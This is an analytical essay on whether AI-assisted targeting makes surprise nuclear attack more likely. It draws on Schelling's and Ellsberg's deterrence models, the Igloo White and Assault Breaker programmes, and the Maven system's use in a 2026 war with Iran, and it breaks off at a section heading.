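# Automated battlefields and strategic stability: whether AI-driven rapid strikes make surprise attack more likely

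## What strategic stability is and how faster strikes could weaken it

An automated battlefield is a network of sensors, software and weapons in which machines do much of the work of finding, choosing and assigning targets. The United States tried to build one during the Vietnam War. Several armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search drone and satellite imagery, list targets and propose a weapon for each.

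Commanders want faster strikes because a force that finds and hits targets quickly tends to win battles. Scholars of nuclear war worry that a government could use the same systems against the missiles, submarines and command posts that a nuclear-armed rival keeps for retaliation, and that a rival expecting this would have a reason to shoot first. Other analysts reply that the same sensors help a defender see an attack coming, and that enough weapons would survive to make the attack pointless. American strategists developed the basic arguments in this debate in the 1950s, when much of the US bomber force was parked on a few crowded airfields, where a surprise attack might have destroyed it.

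### The terms

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. War is still possible, but as the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), it would be a deliberate choice, made because core interests seemed to be at stake. Some writers use the term more broadly to mean the absence of any military conflict between nuclear-armed states, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes both senses. The narrow sense is the useful one for assessing the risk of surprise attack.

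A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's forces before the opponent can use them. Strategists use the term "counterforce" for attacks on weapons, especially nuclear weapons, rather than cities. A pre-emptive strike is one that a state launches because it believes the other side is about to attack.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to eliminate this capability. An attacker can destroy all the weapons, disable the networks that carry the order to fire them, or build missile defences that can stop whatever is launched. Nuclear powers guard against this by hiding submarines at sea, burying missiles in hardened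 silos, and keeping other missiles on mobile launchers, which are vehicles that can transport and fire them.

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from detecting a target to confirming that a strike hit it. A sensor detects an object, an analyst or a program identifies and locates it, someone decides to attack and chooses a weapon, the weapon travels to the target, and a second observation shows whether it hit. Software can cut the time needed to identify a target and assign a weapon from hours to minutes, but it doesn't shorten a missile's flight time.

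Talk of war "at machine speed" often runs together three different things:

- The speed of one strike is the time from detection to impact.
- The number of strikes a day depends also on aircraft, munitions and crews. Software that drafts target lists can raise it without making any single strike faster.
- The length of a war depends on when somebody gives up. A force can hit thousands of targets in a week and still be fighting months later.

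A disarming first strike must hit nearly all of the opponent's retaliatory weapons before the opponent can fire them. A thousand strikes spread evenly over a day come to about 42 an hour, so if the opponent can launch within an hour, most of the thousand would arrive too late. The speed of each strike matters more than the number per day, because it determines whether a weapon reaches a launcher before the launcher drives off and how many minutes the opponent has to react.

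### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two governments that both prefer peace could still attack each other out of fear. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) looked for a model in which even rational players would attack for this reason. The chapter of the same name in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued as Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would rather leave and the householder would rather let him, but each may still fire because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Between governments, a temptation to strike that is too small to cause a war by itself might similarly grow as each side takes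 the other's fear into account.

Schelling at first failed to derive this growth from rational choice. He gave each side a fixed and publicly known chance of attacking irrationally, through madness, error or accident. He valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, being surprised at −0.5 and a simultaneous attack at 0. With these values, both sides hold back if the chance of an irrational attack is 0.2 on each side, and both attack if it is 0.8. The switch comes at 0.5, and fear does not build gradually as the chance approaches that point. Either the chance of an irrational attack is already high enough to justify attacking, or both sides can see that it is not, in which case fear of the other's fear does not make either more likely to attack.

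The spiral returned when Schelling added an imperfect warning system to his analysis. Such a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse, and for a given budget, reducing one error makes the other more common. A government that grows more afraid of attack will accept weaker evidence before it fires, which makes it more likely to fire on a false alarm. Its rival sees the increased danger and usually does the same. Leaders can thus raise the risk of war step by step while remaining calm. This half of Schelling's chapter is the more important one for the argument about AI, because it places the danger in the decision to fire based on what sensors report.

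### A threshold for striking first

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, reduced the problem to a short calculation. How sure must a government be of an enemy attack before striking first looks better than waiting? Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called that probability the "critical risk". In a simplified version, striking first costs *a*, being struck first costs *b*, and no war costs nothing. Let *p* be the probability that a government assigns to an attack by the other side. If it strikes, it pays *a*. If it waits, it pays *b* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, which averages *p* × *b*. Striking is therefore the cheaper choice when

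*p* > *a*/*b*.

The numbers below are invented, and only their ratios matter. If *a* = 40 and *b* = 100, the threshold is 0.40, so a government waits if it puts the chance of attack at 30 per cent and strikes if it puts it at 50 per cent.

Now suppose that both sides automate and first strikes become more effective. The attacker faces less retaliation, so *a* falls to 16. The victim loses more of its forces and suffers more, so *b* rises to 160. The threshold drops to 0.10, so a level of suspicion that both governments could previously have tolerated now gives them a reason to attack.

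A new capability on one side is enough to move both thresholds. If only one state acquires the better strike, its costs become 16 and 100, which gives a threshold of 0.16, while its rival's become 40 and 160, which gives 0.25. Ellsberg found this pattern in a proposal from his own time to put fixed, unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles would have considerably improved an American first strike, but a Soviet first strike could easily have destroyed them. The critical risk would have fallen for both countries, and the Soviets, seeing the stronger American incentive to strike, might also have raised their estimate of *p*. Ellsberg thought this interaction mattered most when both critical risks were already low.

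Warning raises the threshold. Suppose a state's warning system works three times in four, and that a warned state can disperse and shelter enough of its forces to cut its losses from an attack to 40. The average *b* is then (0.75 × 40) + (0.25 × 160) = 70, and the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.23. If its rival has a warning system too, most attempts at surprise will fail, which raises *a*. If a failed surprise attack leads to losses of 60, *a* becomes (0.25 × 16) + (0.75 × 60) = 49, and the threshold rises to 0.70. Schelling included the same effect in his own model and drew the odd but sound conclusion that a rich state may do well to pay for improvements in its enemy's alert system.

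Warning systems also produce false alarms, which raise *p*. When the threshold is 0.10, a small rise can be enough to reach it, although the size of the rise depends on how rare real attacks are. Schelling did not think every improvement in warning was stabilising. He showed that two sides with identical systems and equal chances of deliberate attack would be better off with no warning at all, provided that they valued a successful surprise attack less than peace.

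Retaliatory forces that can survive an attack do more than warning does to reduce the incentive to strike first. If enough of the victim's missiles remain to devastate the attacker, *a* comes close to *b*. With *a* = 95 and *b* = 100, the threshold is 0.95. When *a* equals *b*, the threshold reaches 1, and a government gains nothing by striking first even if it is certain that an attack is coming. Ellsberg favored missile submarines, bombers kept in the air, and hardened or mobile missiles for this purpose, because they protect a force without adding much to its power to strike first. Schelling compared the two sides to gunfighters. If each will live long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither has a reason to draw first. They also don't have to react quickly to what may be a false alarm, a benefit Schelling also stressed in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article on accidental and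 mistaken attack.

Having more missiles can also protect a force. In one of Schelling's examples, each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's, and the defender needs 100 survivors to retaliate adequately. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker must fire just over 200 missiles at a force of 200, more than 800 at a force of 400, and more than 2,400 at a force of 800. Better finding and aiming would undo much of this protection. If each attacking missile had a nine-in-ten chance of destroying its target, fewer than 800 would be enough against the force of 800.

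Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a first strike that misses even one submarine probably makes victory meaningless. *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (Zachary Davis, 2019) makes a similar point: slightly better odds of destroying all but a few of an enemy's weapons still leave catastrophic risks. This argument is convincing when the alternative to attacking is peace, but less so in a crisis. A leader who believes that war is coming anyway compares the harm expected after striking first (*a*) with the harm of being struck first (*b*) multiplied by its probability (*p*). A strike that removes most of the enemy's warheads might then look worthwhile even if some survive. Much depends on how leaders think about partial destruction. If ten ruined cities are as unacceptable to them as a hundred, *a* stays near *b* and partial success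 brings almost no benefit, but if they see a large difference, striking first remains tempting.

### The two positions

People who expect automation to encourage surprise attack think it lowers *a* and raises *b*. Horowitz describes how this could happen. Drones could continuously watch mobile launchers, algorithms could merge data from many sensors quickly enough to follow the launchers in near real time, and sensors in narrow sea passages could detect submarines on their way out. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, applies the worry to a state with a large lead in AI, whose rivals could no longer count on their surviving weapons to protect them.

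Davis notes that even a theoretical ability to disarm an opponent sets off a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety frighten another into responding. Some responses, such as more camouflage and thicker concrete, are harmless. More dangerously, a frightened government may adopt launch on warning, which means firing its nuclear missiles after it detects an incoming attack but before the attack lands, or it may give local commanders the authority to fire. Horowitz adds that fast conventional warfare could also push states toward these dangerous responses, since leaders may fear losing before they have had time to think. A false alarm then does more damage, and there is less time to find out that it is false. Leaders under stress are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the Arms Control Association's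 *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that the outputs of AI systems sound confident even when they are wrong.

Sceptics doubt that *a* will fall very much. Horowitz points out that after an attacker locates a launcher, the position has to reach a weapon and the weapon has to travel, by which time the launcher may have moved. The attacker would have to manage this for every launcher at once, across a large country, against an opponent trying to hide them. Submarines are even harder targets because seawater blocks radar, underwater drones have little endurance, and a navy can mislead listeners by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

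The sceptics also expect AI to improve warning. Software that recognises a launch sooner gives the person who must decide more time. *Out of the Loop Again* reviews the case for automated nuclear response, whose advocates hope it will make early-warning systems less likely to miss a real attack. An article in War on the Rocks proposes an algorithm that would present leaders with the case against launching when fear of an attack overwhelms them. Armed forces are also reluctant to hand over nuclear decisions, because they want systems that work and dislike losing control of their most destructive weapons. Horowitz thinks the states most confident in their second strike will take the fewest risks with AI.

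Both sides could accept the inequality and still disagree about the sizes of *a*, *b* and *p*. Horowitz considers the evidence on AI in nuclear forces too thin to support even a weak empirical claim. The sceptics look stronger on *a*, where physics and hiding places are on their side, than on *p*. A launcher that would in fact survive does little to calm a government that doubts it. Evidence from conventional wars, Cold War programmes and crisis games is indirect, but there is more of it, and it bears on different quantities:

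| Case | Quantity | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Igloo White and Assault Breaker, American systems of the Cold War | *a* | Did automated strike networks promise more than they could deliver? |
| The Maven targeting system in the 2026 war with Iran | *a*, through strikes per day | Does a higher volume of strikes disarm an opponent? |
| The hunt for Iran's mobile launchers, 2025–2026 | *a* and *b* | How much of a dispersed missile force survives? |
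| The 2025 strikes on Russian bombers and the India–Pakistan conflict | *a* and *p* | How do nuclear-armed states react to strikes on their territory and forces? |
| Machine warning, from the Soviet RYaN programme onwards | *p* and the average *b* | Does automated warning calm leaders or alarm them? |
| Crisis games and experiments | *p* | Do fast AI systems change what players expect of each other? |
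| A war over Taiwan | all three | Could conventional speed bring on a nuclear decision? |
| Human-control pledges and proposed agreements | mainly *p* | Can promises and shared information reduce the fear of attack? |

### What the model leaves out

No government calculates *a*/*b*, and nobody could put reliable numbers on either cost. Ellsberg called his framework "a machine for asking useful questions" and denied that it could provide answers. It can still help analysts judge whether a new weapon raises or lowers the threshold, even without a reliable value for the threshold itself.

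Assuming that a state loses nothing if there is no war also makes peace look better than it may be. A state in a crisis may expect to lose territory, an ally or its regime if it holds back. If that loss is *c*, the threshold becomes (*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*). With *a* = 40, *b* = 100 and *c* = 20, it falls from 0.40 to 0.25, although no weapon has changed. Diplomacy can reduce *c* directly by making peace more bearable for the losing side.

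The formula also treats the choice as a one-time decision, but leaders can wait an hour or a week and learn more. On 19 October 1962, three days into the Cuban missile crisis, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that he saw no solution except immediate military action. Davis uses the episode to argue that faster decisions are not always better, since the two governments settled the crisis by diplomacy ten days later. A leader with a secure second strike can more easily risk waiting, but waiting feels more dangerous when the other side has a shorter kill chain.

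Allies complicate matters further, because a surveillance and strike network that threatens a rival's missiles may also help defend a partner from invasion, and so prevent the conventional war in which nuclear fears would arise. Davis expects AI to strengthen American alliances in this way, at least at first. But a mischievous third party might also provoke a war between two others with an attack that neither could trace, a possibility for which Schelling cites the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns.

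## Igloo White and Assault Breaker: automated strike plans of the Cold War

In October 1969 General William Westmoreland, the US Army's chief of staff, told the Association of the United States Army that "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield" (*Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*). He predicted that data links, computers and automated fire control would allow enemy forces to be "located, tracked, and targeted almost instantaneously". Surveillance would run day and night, the first shot would nearly always kill, and the Army would need fewer troops to pin an enemy down.

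Vietnam had shaped this forecast. American units there had plenty of helicopters and firepower but often could not find the enemy, and Westmoreland partly accepted a comparison of the Army to a giant without eyes. By the time of the speech, the Air Force had been running a large trial of computer-assisted targeting in southern Laos for almost two years.

### How Igloo White worked

Igloo White grew out of a wish to bomb North Vietnam less. In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara concluded that air attacks on the North were not stopping men and supplies from reaching the South. Heavier attacks might have drawn in China or the Soviet Union. Correll (2004), in *Igloo White*, recounts how the Jasons, university scientists who advised the Pentagon, proposed a barrier of mines and electronic sensors instead. McNamara argued that the barrier would also show the world that the United States only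 wanted to protect the South. The Marines never finished the planned ground section across Vietnam. The section in Laos, known as Igloo White, monitored the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route, from late 1967 until the end of 1972.

It worked in four steps:

1. Aircraft dropped battery-powered sensors beside the trail in strings of five or six, so that at least three in each string would survive. The commonest type stuck in the ground like a dart and detected vibrations. Others hung in the trees from camouflaged parachutes and picked up engines and voices. The network had some 20,000 sensors, and aircraft had to keep replacing them because the batteries lasted only a few weeks.
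2. The signals were too weak to reach the base in Thailand, so an aircraft circled day and night to relay them. At first this was a converted airliner with a crew of 17 or 18, and later a light aircraft with one pilot.
3. At the Infiltration Surveillance Center in Nakhon Phanom, Thailand, two of the most powerful IBM computers then available matched each signal to a map of the trail. From the order in which the sensors in a string went off, analysts could work out a convoy's speed and direction and predict where it would be next.
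4. An airborne command post sent in strike aircraft, which could sometimes arrive within five minutes. The sensors could not give the position of a single truck, so crews used weapons that covered the whole zone where the trucks should be.

This was a kill chain in the modern sense, and it was fast in good conditions, but its last step, checking whether the strike had hit anything, barely worked. Many of the night attacks on predicted positions produced flashes but no real evidence of damage. In *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, Nalty (2005) quotes Major General Alton Slay, who helped run the air campaign, doubting that anyone could prove these attacks had destroyed a single truck. The most effective aircraft against trucks was the AC-130 gunship, which was slow and mostly found its own targets with infrared and low-light cameras.

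### Truck counts and decoys

Nalty puts the cost of the surveillance equipment at $1.68 billion, with another $450 million for laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft. The running costs are less certain, because Nalty gives about $200 million a year in one chapter and at least $2 billion in total in another, which would fit a system that ran for ten years rather than five.

The Air Force justified the expense with truck counts. It reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. Yet North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970. Staff of a Senate subcommittee observed that the 1970–71 total far exceeded the number of trucks American embassy officials believed were in all of North Vietnam. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 per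 cent, which would reduce 20,000 to 5,000.

Correll considers that discount arbitrary and suspects the Senate staff of political motives. He also cites the Air Force historian Eduard Mark, who found a rough match between the number of trucks North Vietnam imported and the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed. That makes wild exaggeration less likely, but it doesn't support the larger totals, which include damaged trucks that could be repaired and hit again.

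The sensors produced many false alarms because wind, thunder and frogs could all set them off. The North Vietnamese caused more by driving animals along the trail and hanging buckets of urine in the trees, which could mislead a chemical detector that responded to sweat and urine. They also learned to tell a sensor drop from a bombing run, because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle and the sensors fell more slowly than bombs. Once they knew roughly where the sensors were, they could hunt them down, drive around them or play recordings of truck engines near them.

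A worse problem was that the Air Force could place sensors only on roads it already knew about. Nalty estimates that the trail may eventually have included 12,000 miles of roads and paths, and work crews were adding a mile or two a day even at the height of the bombing. By January 1973, a truck could drive the length of the trail under a canopy of branches and vines, coming into the open only to cross streams.

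Thomas Thayer, a Pentagon analyst, estimated that more than two-thirds of the cargo sent down the trail reached the battlefield. Some officers still thought the campaign was worthwhile. Colonel Herman Gilster, who had analysed it for the Air Force, argued that the supplies getting through fell sharply in the last two dry seasons, and that North Vietnam might have invaded in 1972 because its stocks in the South were running down. A campaign of attrition can be useful at that rate, but a first strike that missed two-thirds of the enemy's missiles would be catastrophic for the attacker. The comparison is somewhat unfair to modern systems, which can detect targets by sight as well as sound. Nalty also expects that ground sensors would do better in open country such as the Sinai desert. But the Air Force had years to practise on the same stretch of jungle, and its opponent still adapted faster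 than the network improved.

### Sensors and the invasion of 1972

Igloo White also tested whether sensors could give strategic warning, meaning signs days or weeks ahead that an enemy is preparing to attack. On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. Less than two years earlier, Senator Barry Goldwater had called sensors "one of the greatest steps forward in warfare since gunpowder". After the invasion, Representative Joseph Addabbo asked why Congress should pay for more of them when the enemy had crossed the border without warning.

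Colonel Sheridan Moran of Air Force intelligence replied that the sensors had detected unusual traffic north of the border and in Laos. He conceded that the size and frequency of the convoys had not revealed that North Vietnam had switched from slipping troops into the South for sudden raids to planning a full-scale invasion. C. V. Sturdevant, an analyst at the Air Force's Pacific headquarters, found that much of the equipment had probably come by roads that nobody was monitoring.

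More sensors might have closed that gap, though Sturdevant thought the expense and loss of life would have been prohibitive. Even then, the sensors would not have shown what the convoys were for. People who expect AI to give defenders better warning have to show that it helps them judge intentions as well as count vehicles.

American forces last used the network to watch for North Vietnamese violations of the January 1973 ceasefire. They used about 300 sensors, and the last batteries ran out in June. General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, doubted that charts of sensor signals would convince an international monitoring body the way photographs or prisoners' statements might.

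### Assault Breaker

The next attempt was aimed at a much stronger opponent, the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, which was rapidly modernising its large tank armies in Europe in the 1970s. NATO planned to use short-range nuclear weapons if its front line broke, but American officials doubted that European governments would approve their use in time, and the growing Soviet nuclear arsenal made using them more dangerous. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, wanted precise conventional weapons to replace the nuclear ones in this role. In 1978 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a programme called Assault Breaker to find out whether they could.

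The concept combined technologies that the Army and Air Force had been developing separately. An aircraft well behind NATO's lines would use radar to find tank columns far behind the enemy's front, including moving ones. A data link would carry the radar picture to a ground centre, where computers combined it with other intelligence and commanders chose a target. A missile would then fly toward the column, and the radar aircraft would send it corrections as the tanks moved. The missile would release submunitions over the target, small guided weapons that searched for tanks by their heat and attacked without further instructions. One type glided into the tank, and another, called Skeet, fired a metal slug down at it from about 100 metres.

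*Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), a study of DARPA's record, describes the trials at White Sands, New Mexico. The missiles proved accurate enough, but an alternative seeker that used short-wave radar failed, and DARPA dropped it in 1980. The final series of tests, in late 1982, included several failures, and the Skeets hit nothing. But in the last test, five gliding submunitions hit five parked tanks, one each, with a radar on the ground standing in for the aircraft. DARPA had shown that the main parts could work, but not that the whole system could hit a moving column, let alone one whose crews were jamming the radar or shooting at the aircraft.

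DARPA's *Assault Breaker*, a short history by the agency, credits the programme with laying the foundation for several successful weapons, but Van Atta and colleagues report that the integrated system never reached the field. It would have made the Army depend on Air Force radar, and it competed for money with the tanks and fighters that the two services were already buying. Each service took the parts it liked, so the Army got a ballistic missile, ATACMS, and the Air Force got a radar aircraft, JSTARS, which the Army could also use. Both went to the 1991 Gulf War, where two JSTARS aircraft still in development tracked Iraqi columns for other aircraft to attack. Assault Breaker's central idea had been to send new target positions to a missile in flight, which JSTARS still could not do in 2003. A related DARPA project to combine intelligence by computer led to a system that NATO forces used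 in Bosnia, and was an ancestor of present-day targeting software such as Maven.

### How Moscow read it

Soviet officers took the idea very seriously. They called such a network a "reconnaissance-strike complex", in which sensors, computers and long-range precision weapons worked as one system. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, became the best-known advocate of the view that these systems would transform war. In May 1984 he told the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that new technology could make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive, bringing them close to weapons of mass destruction in effect. A later US Department of Defense study judged that the Soviet military was perhaps the first to argue that a new revolution in military affairs had begun.

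Ogarkov spoke about a year and a half after the last White Sands test, when the evidence for the complete American system amounted to a few hits on parked tanks. If fear of surprise attack depends on what a rival believes, a demonstration can increase that fear long before the weapon works. But Ogarkov also had a reason to make the threat sound large, because praising American electronics could help him get money for better Soviet ones. Motta (2023), in *The "Ogarkov Doctrine" and the End of World Bipolarity*, describes a struggle in the 1980s between Soviet political and military leaders over how to divide the country's money.

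Ogarkov mostly called for reform. In his articles he attacked "inertia of thought" and urged bold experiments, new weapons and new ways of fighting. The General Staff was also preparing to fight a large war in Europe without nuclear weapons. These preparations seem to have begun around 1977, the year before Assault Breaker, so the American programme cannot have caused them, though it did threaten the tank armies that such a war would depend on. Catching up was difficult. The heads of the arms industry had more say than the General Staff over which weapons the country built, and Ogarkov lost the top post in September 1984. He made the same case again in a book the following year.

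The signs of Soviet fear of a surprise attack in these years concern nuclear weapons. In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services began RYaN, a programme to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear strike. Soviet military planners would have preferred to strike first in a nuclear war but were deeply pessimistic about being able to do so, so they made extensive preparations to launch on warning or to retaliate after being hit. All of this can be explained without Assault Breaker, whose missiles were meant for tank columns in central Europe and could not have reached the silos and submarines that carried most of the Soviet deterrent.

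The record therefore points mainly to a Soviet effort to catch up, but it is incomplete, since published articles by an ambitious marshal reveal little about what the leadership feared in private. A fully deployed Assault Breaker might also have created pressure to strike first with conventional weapons. The system would have relied on a handful of large radar aircraft, and a Soviet commander planning an offensive, or expecting one, would have had good reason to destroy them in the first hours. Ellsberg had found the same mix of striking power and vulnerability in the proposal to put unprotected missiles in Europe. NATO and the Warsaw Pact never tested this. JSTARS and ATACMS were first used in combat in 1991, the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

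## The Maven targeting system in the 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Their staffs used the Maven Smart System, a program that puts detection, choice of weapon and strike order on one screen. Conditions for automated targeting were nearly ideal, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and soon lost control of its airspace. If a high volume of strikes can disarm an opponent or end a war early, it should have done so in this war.

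### From sensor to strike order

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to get software that could search drone video, because American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir soon became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the platform the project produced.

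The work starts with collecting data. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected its version of Maven to 179 sources in 2024 and has added many since. The sources include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written reports. Analysts used to gather such material from machines that could not exchange files, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that this took 97 per cent of their time and left 3 per cent for analysis. If that is roughly right, putting everything on one map could give them thirty times as many hours for analysis, even before AI is used on any images.

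Computer-vision models then search satellite images and live video for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each one. An analyst confirms or rejects each label. This check matters because, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven was about 60 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy was below 30 per cent. The models have probably improved since then.

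Once a user selects a target, the program lists the aircraft and other weapons that could reach it and ranks them by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, sends the order from the same screen and watches the sensor feeds to see what the strike did. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move each target by hand through eight or nine systems.

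Since late 2024 the platform has also included a language model, Anthropic's Claude, although the Pentagon and the company fell out in 2026 over limits on its military use. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask the system for lists of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by importance. After a strike, it can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, said it can also be used to search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but helps other software identify points of interest.

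An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a further fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply, an hour's work would take little more than a minute. CSIS repeats the claim but doesn't explain how anyone measured the gains, which could only apply to the desk work.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

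The most-quoted evidence for Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The corps first tried the system in August 2020, without much success. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by 2022, 20 of its soldiers could do targeting work that had required 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

In a comparison published in 2024, researchers at Georgetown University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory measured the corps against the 2003 cell for time-critical targets, reputedly the most efficient in American military history. The corps matched the cell's performance with about one per cent of the staff. Each person therefore did about a hundred times as much work, but this isn't evidence of faster strikes, because the two teams performed about equally well.

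The conditions also differed. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, while the corps was directing artillery and missiles in an exercise. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider planning air strikes significantly more complex than directing artillery and missiles. Still, even a tenfold reduction in staff would be valuable to any army. A small team might also reveal less before a surprise attack, though it can't hide the ships and tanker aircraft that have to move into position.

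### A thousand targets in a day

CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, the 38th day of the campaign. Earlier official totals were just over 1,000 after one day, nearly 2,000 after about 100 hours and over 5,000 after ten days. All four totals are rounded, so the daily rates below are approximate.

| Period | Targets struck in the period | Rate per day |
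|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hour 24 to hour 100 | 1,000 | 315 |
| Hour 100 to the end of day 10 | 3,000 | 515 |
| Day 11 to day 38 | 8,000 | 285 |

The whole campaign averaged about 340 a day. The pace dropped by two-thirds after the first day and never returned to the opening level.

Meanwhile, use of Maven was rising. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use grew by 89 per cent in one month. Daily volume at one point reached about 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. If a shortage of analysis had been limiting the campaign, greater use of the software should have led to more strikes. The limit was more likely the supply of aircraft, munitions and rested crews, or of targets worth attacking. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what the increased use had produced in Iran.

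CSIS calls the first day's strikes a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't name the earlier campaign it is using for comparison. One possible baseline is the 1991 Gulf War, when American-planned strikes hit over 150 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*. The increase from that baseline is about sevenfold, and it reflects 35 years of other improvements as well as AI. For example, most American bombs in 1991 were unguided, so crews often needed several to do the work of one modern weapon.

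Planners had also prepared for the first day well in advance. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, drawing on The Washington Post, reports that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Many of these would have been easy to list early, because headquarters, radar sites and factories seldom move. The White House's breakdown of the campaign, which Klare quotes, includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

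Nobody has published the share of the first thousand targets that came from prepared lists, but the later pace allows a rough guess. From the second day to the 38th, American forces struck about 320 targets a day. If that was as fast as they could plan new strikes, they must have planned the other 680 or so of the first thousand before the war began. The true number is probably higher, since the later strikes also drew on old lists. AI may well have helped compile those lists, but saving weeks of peacetime staff work is different from finding a target and hitting it within minutes.

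This will do little to reassure a state that fears surprise attack. An attacker planning a disarming first strike would also prepare its target list in peacetime and choose the date, so the first day of the war resembles such a strike more closely than any later day. That day showed that a well-equipped air force can hit a thousand known places in 24 hours, but a list of known places would not cover submarines or mobile launchers.

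### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

American air forces normally plan their strikes through an air tasking order, a document that assigns every flight in a 24-hour period. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the standard timetable, which begins 72 hours before the first flight. Commanders spend the first 12 hours setting objectives. Staff then take 24 hours to build and rank the target list and 30 hours to match targets with weapons and aircraft, and these two stages overlap by 12 hours. Writing the order takes another 6 hours, and units have the last 12 to prepare.

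Faster analysis shortens only some of this. Suppose, to take a simple invented case, that the cycle had three equal stages of 24 hours and that software made two of them ten times faster. Each of those would take 2.4 hours, but the third would still take 24, so the total would be

2.4 + 2.4 + 24 = 28.8 hours.

Speeding up two-thirds of the work tenfold makes the whole cycle only 2.5 times faster. Even if the two accelerated stages took no time, the rest would still take 24 hours, and the cycle would be only three times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

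In the real timetable, the stages that software could speed up, from building the target list to writing the order, take 48 of the 72 hours once the overlap is subtracted. Setting objectives and preparing the aircraft take the other 24. If the middle stages ran ten times faster, the total would, by coincidence, again be 28.8 hours.

The tenfold estimate is also optimistic. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could produce a schedule of aircraft and targets in minutes, much as parcel companies plan their deliveries, but that people would still need a few hours to review and correct it. They doubt that AI can reliably choose the weapon and plan the attack for each target. Much of the information it would need is in spreadsheets and slides that individual units keep in their own formats. They found no Air Force tool that managed the whole cycle.

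A 72-hour cycle can still support a thousand strikes a day. Staffs start a new cycle every day, so several run at once, and each day's aircraft carry out plans begun three days earlier. But the delay limits how recent the information is. Planners lock the target list 36 hours before the first flight, and changing dozens of targets after that disrupts the whole schedule. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, was frustrated that he had to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen newly urgent targets.

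Commanders can quickly divert aircraft to a few urgent targets outside the cycle. Akita (2026), in *How AI speeds “kill chain” in US attacks on Iran*, cites a claim that the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the opening day took 11 minutes and 23 seconds from acquiring the target to completion. The claim comes from a think tank linked to the United Arab Emirates, which took no part in the strike, and a figure exact to the second deserves suspicion. Even if the figure is correct, one strike at that speed doesn't show that an air force could carry out hundreds at once.

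### Did faster strikes shorten the war?

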